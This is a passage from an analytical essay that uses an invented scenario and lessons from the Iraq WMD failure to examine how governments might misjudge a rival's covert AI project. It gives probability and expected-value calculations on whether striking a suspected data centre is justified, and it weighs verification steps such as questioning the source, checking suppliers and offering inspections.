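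Analysts first put the chance of a secret project at 30 per cent. They give the technician's account a likelihood ratio of 3, the power use 1.5 and the missing chips 1.2. Multiplying these gives 5.4, which raises the estimate to 70 per cent. Each error made over Iraq could distort that figure or how leaders use it.

The first could come before any evidence arrives. If the rival's last big model had surprised the analysts, they might resolve never to be surprised again and start with an estimate of 60 per cent instead of 30. The same three pieces of evidence would then raise their estimate to 89 per cent.

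Next, the analysts use satellites to look for the heat that 120 megawatts must produce, and find none. They decide that the rival is cooling the hall with river water. That is possible, but they could test it by checking whether the works has a large enough intake and whether the river is warmer downstream. If they check neither, they are treating the missing heat as Iraq analysts treated the missing trailers.

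An allied intelligence service has the technician and will not let anyone else question him. He describes the racks and cabling correctly, but anyone who had worked in an ordinary data centre could do the same. It would be more useful to know whether he was employed at the works when he says he was. If he made the story up, the estimate drops from 70 per cent to 44, and the government loses its main reason for thinking that the project is at this site.

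The power use and the missing chips may have a single explanation that is not military. A company could be running a commercial data centre on smuggled chips and hiding it from foreign officials who enforce export controls. It would use as much power as a military project and have the same reasons for secrecy. Analysts who consider only whether the works is still making aluminium might decide that it isn't and conclude that the site must be military. They may also see more trucks at the works after the technician's report only because satellites have started photographing it every day.

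Analysts then write in the estimate, with "high confidence", that the rival has a covert AI project. Dissent from electrical engineers who think the site is commercial appears in an annex. The head of government, who has promised that the rival will never reach superintelligence first, asks every morning for more about the hall but never what else it could be. A minister shows the public an artist's drawing based on the technician's sketch. He also plays a recording of a manager ordering staff to delete their training logs, though a smuggler afraid of export controls might give the same order.

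### The chance that a strike works

Suppose the government avoids all these errors and still arrives at 70 per cent. If the project exists, analysts think there is a 60 per cent chance that it is at the works. If it is there, they think there is a 50 per cent chance that destroying the site would stop the work. The chance that a strike achieves its aim is:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21

| What the strike hits | Chance |
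|---|---|
| There is no secret project | 30% |
| The project exists, but somewhere else | 28% |
| The right site, but the work continues | 21% |
| The right site, and the work stops | 21% |

The government would have a 58 per cent chance of bombing the wrong place, even though an adviser could truthfully say that the project probably exists, that this is probably the site, and that a strike has an even chance of stopping the work.

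Delaney makes a similar calculation for MAIM in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would attack American AI projects, and if it attacked, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent.

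Under the break-even rule, the probability that the project exists must exceed *C* ÷ (*q* × *H*), where *C* is the expected loss from a strike, *q* is the chance that the strike stops a real project, and *H* is the harm averted if it does. Here *q* is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. If the strike itself causes a loss of 1 and a nuclear war would cause a loss of 100, each percentage point of risk that the strike leads to nuclear war adds 1 to *C*.

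| Risk of nuclear war | *C* | *H* | Threshold | Strike at 70%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 83% | No |
| None | 1 | 10 | 33% | Yes |
| 1% | 2 | 10 | 67% | Yes, just |
| 5% | 6 | 10 | 200% | Never |
| 5% | 6 | 40 | 50% | Yes |

If *H* is 10, a strike that is marginal at a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war is not worth carrying out at a 5 per cent risk, even if the project certainly exists. No intelligence agency could measure the risk precisely enough to distinguish 1 per cent from 5.

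*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for nuclear first strikes in which the gain needed to justify a strike rises with the destruction retaliation would cause. It argues that this restraint is missing from a race to AGI, because the winner would be too powerful for anyone to retaliate against. That could tempt a state to rush its own project. But the restraint still applies to bombing a rival's data centre, because the attack would leave the rival's missiles intact.

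The last row of the table shows that a large enough *H* can justify almost any strike. Leaders who might set *H* at the full harm of being dominated, say 200, should reduce it to reflect the three doubts that Patell and Guest describe. Suppose the government sees an even chance that AI can bring dominance, that this rival would then achieve it, and that the rival would use it to crush others. If each chance is 50 per cent, *H* is 200 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 25. With a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war, the threshold is then 80 per cent and the government should hold back. If the rival's assurances cut the last chance to 20 per cent, *H* falls to 10, and no strike is worthwhile at that risk.

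Covert sabotage looks much easier to justify. If the harm from sabotage is only 0.1 and *H* is 4, the threshold is 8 per cent. But a government that acts at such a low threshold will often damage harmless data centres, and the consequences may be worse than it expects. Wildeford and Delaney recall that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

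### How far the Iraq analogy goes

Some differences from Iraq weaken the case for striking an AI project. When Israel bombed the Syrian reactor in 2007, it destroyed the thing it feared. A trained AI model is a set of files, and the staff may keep a copy in another city. The rival would still need many chips to run that copy at scale, so a strike could slow the rival down, but perhaps not for long.

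The attacker might also never find out that it had been wrong. The United States learned the truth about Iraq because it occupied the country and searched it for more than a year. After a missile strike on a nuclear-armed state, the attacker would not get inside to inspect the site. The rival would say that the building was harmless whether or not it was, and broken chips would not show what they had been used for. The analysts who made the mistake might then advise on the next strike with more confidence than before.

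*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let its members take "Protective Actions" against a state that was building superintelligence, with narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort. As a check, it would require a review of each action. A review would be valuable, but the reviewers would need access to the site or to the evidence behind the strike to judge whether the attacker was right.

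Other differences favour acting. In 2002, US agencies thought Iraq was probably years from a nuclear weapon, and if Iraq had built one, the United States could still have deterred its use. A government facing an intelligence recursion might have only months, and deterrence might not work afterwards. Rendall and colleagues report that some experts fear superintelligence could find and destroy an opponent's nuclear missiles, while others expect countermeasures to protect them. If the fear is justified, waiting could be an irreversible mistake.

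Some hidden weapons programmes are real, and the Iraq failure does not show that warnings of them are usually false. Before the 1991 war the same agencies had failed to detect much of Iraq's nuclear programme, and the Syrian reactor was real. In the invented case, a government that dismissed the technician as another Curveball would be overcorrecting for the error of 2003, just as the analysts of 2002 had overcorrected for what they missed before 1991. With a 70 per cent chance that the project exists, the sensible response is to take the warning seriously and find out more, which may not require a strike.

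### Steps that buy information

A large AI project leaves more to check than a few trailers did. The government in the invented case could take several steps before it decided:

- Insist on questioning the technician directly, and look for pay records or former colleagues who can place him at the works.
- Ask suppliers what they delivered there. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres need many specialised components besides AI chips, and that suppliers' public statements and private records could reveal a hidden site.
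- Ask the rival to explain the power use and the missing chips. UNSCOM learned a great deal in 1995 by confronting Iraq with its imports of growth medium. The question would alert the rival, but moving 100,000 chips would be hard to hide from satellites already watching the works.
- Offer an exchange of visits, with a check for hidden rooms and a power meter left behind. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors might one day examine a site and report only whether it broke the rules, which would protect its other secrets.

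Breaking into the site's computers would also produce information, but at greater risk. AI Frontiers notes that spying to learn how far a rival has got is hard to distinguish from spying to steal its work.

The value of these steps depends on the stakes and the time available. In the row of the table where *C* is 2 and *H* is 10, a strike is barely worthwhile, since striking at once is worth 0.21 × 10 − 2 = 0.1. Suppose the government could learn for certain whether the project is at the works. There is a 42 per cent chance that it is, and a strike would then be worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. Waiting for the answer is therefore worth 0.42 × 3 = 1.26 if it comes in time. Even if a late answer were worth nothing, waiting would be better as long as the chance of an answer in time was at least 8 per cent.

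With *H* at 40, striking at once is worth 6.4 and waiting is worth at most 7.56, so waiting is better only if the answer has at least an 85 per cent chance of coming in time. A government that believes the stakes are this high therefore needs to know how soon the rival could finish, as well as whether the project exists. The technician only installed the chips and probably could not tell the government about the timing.
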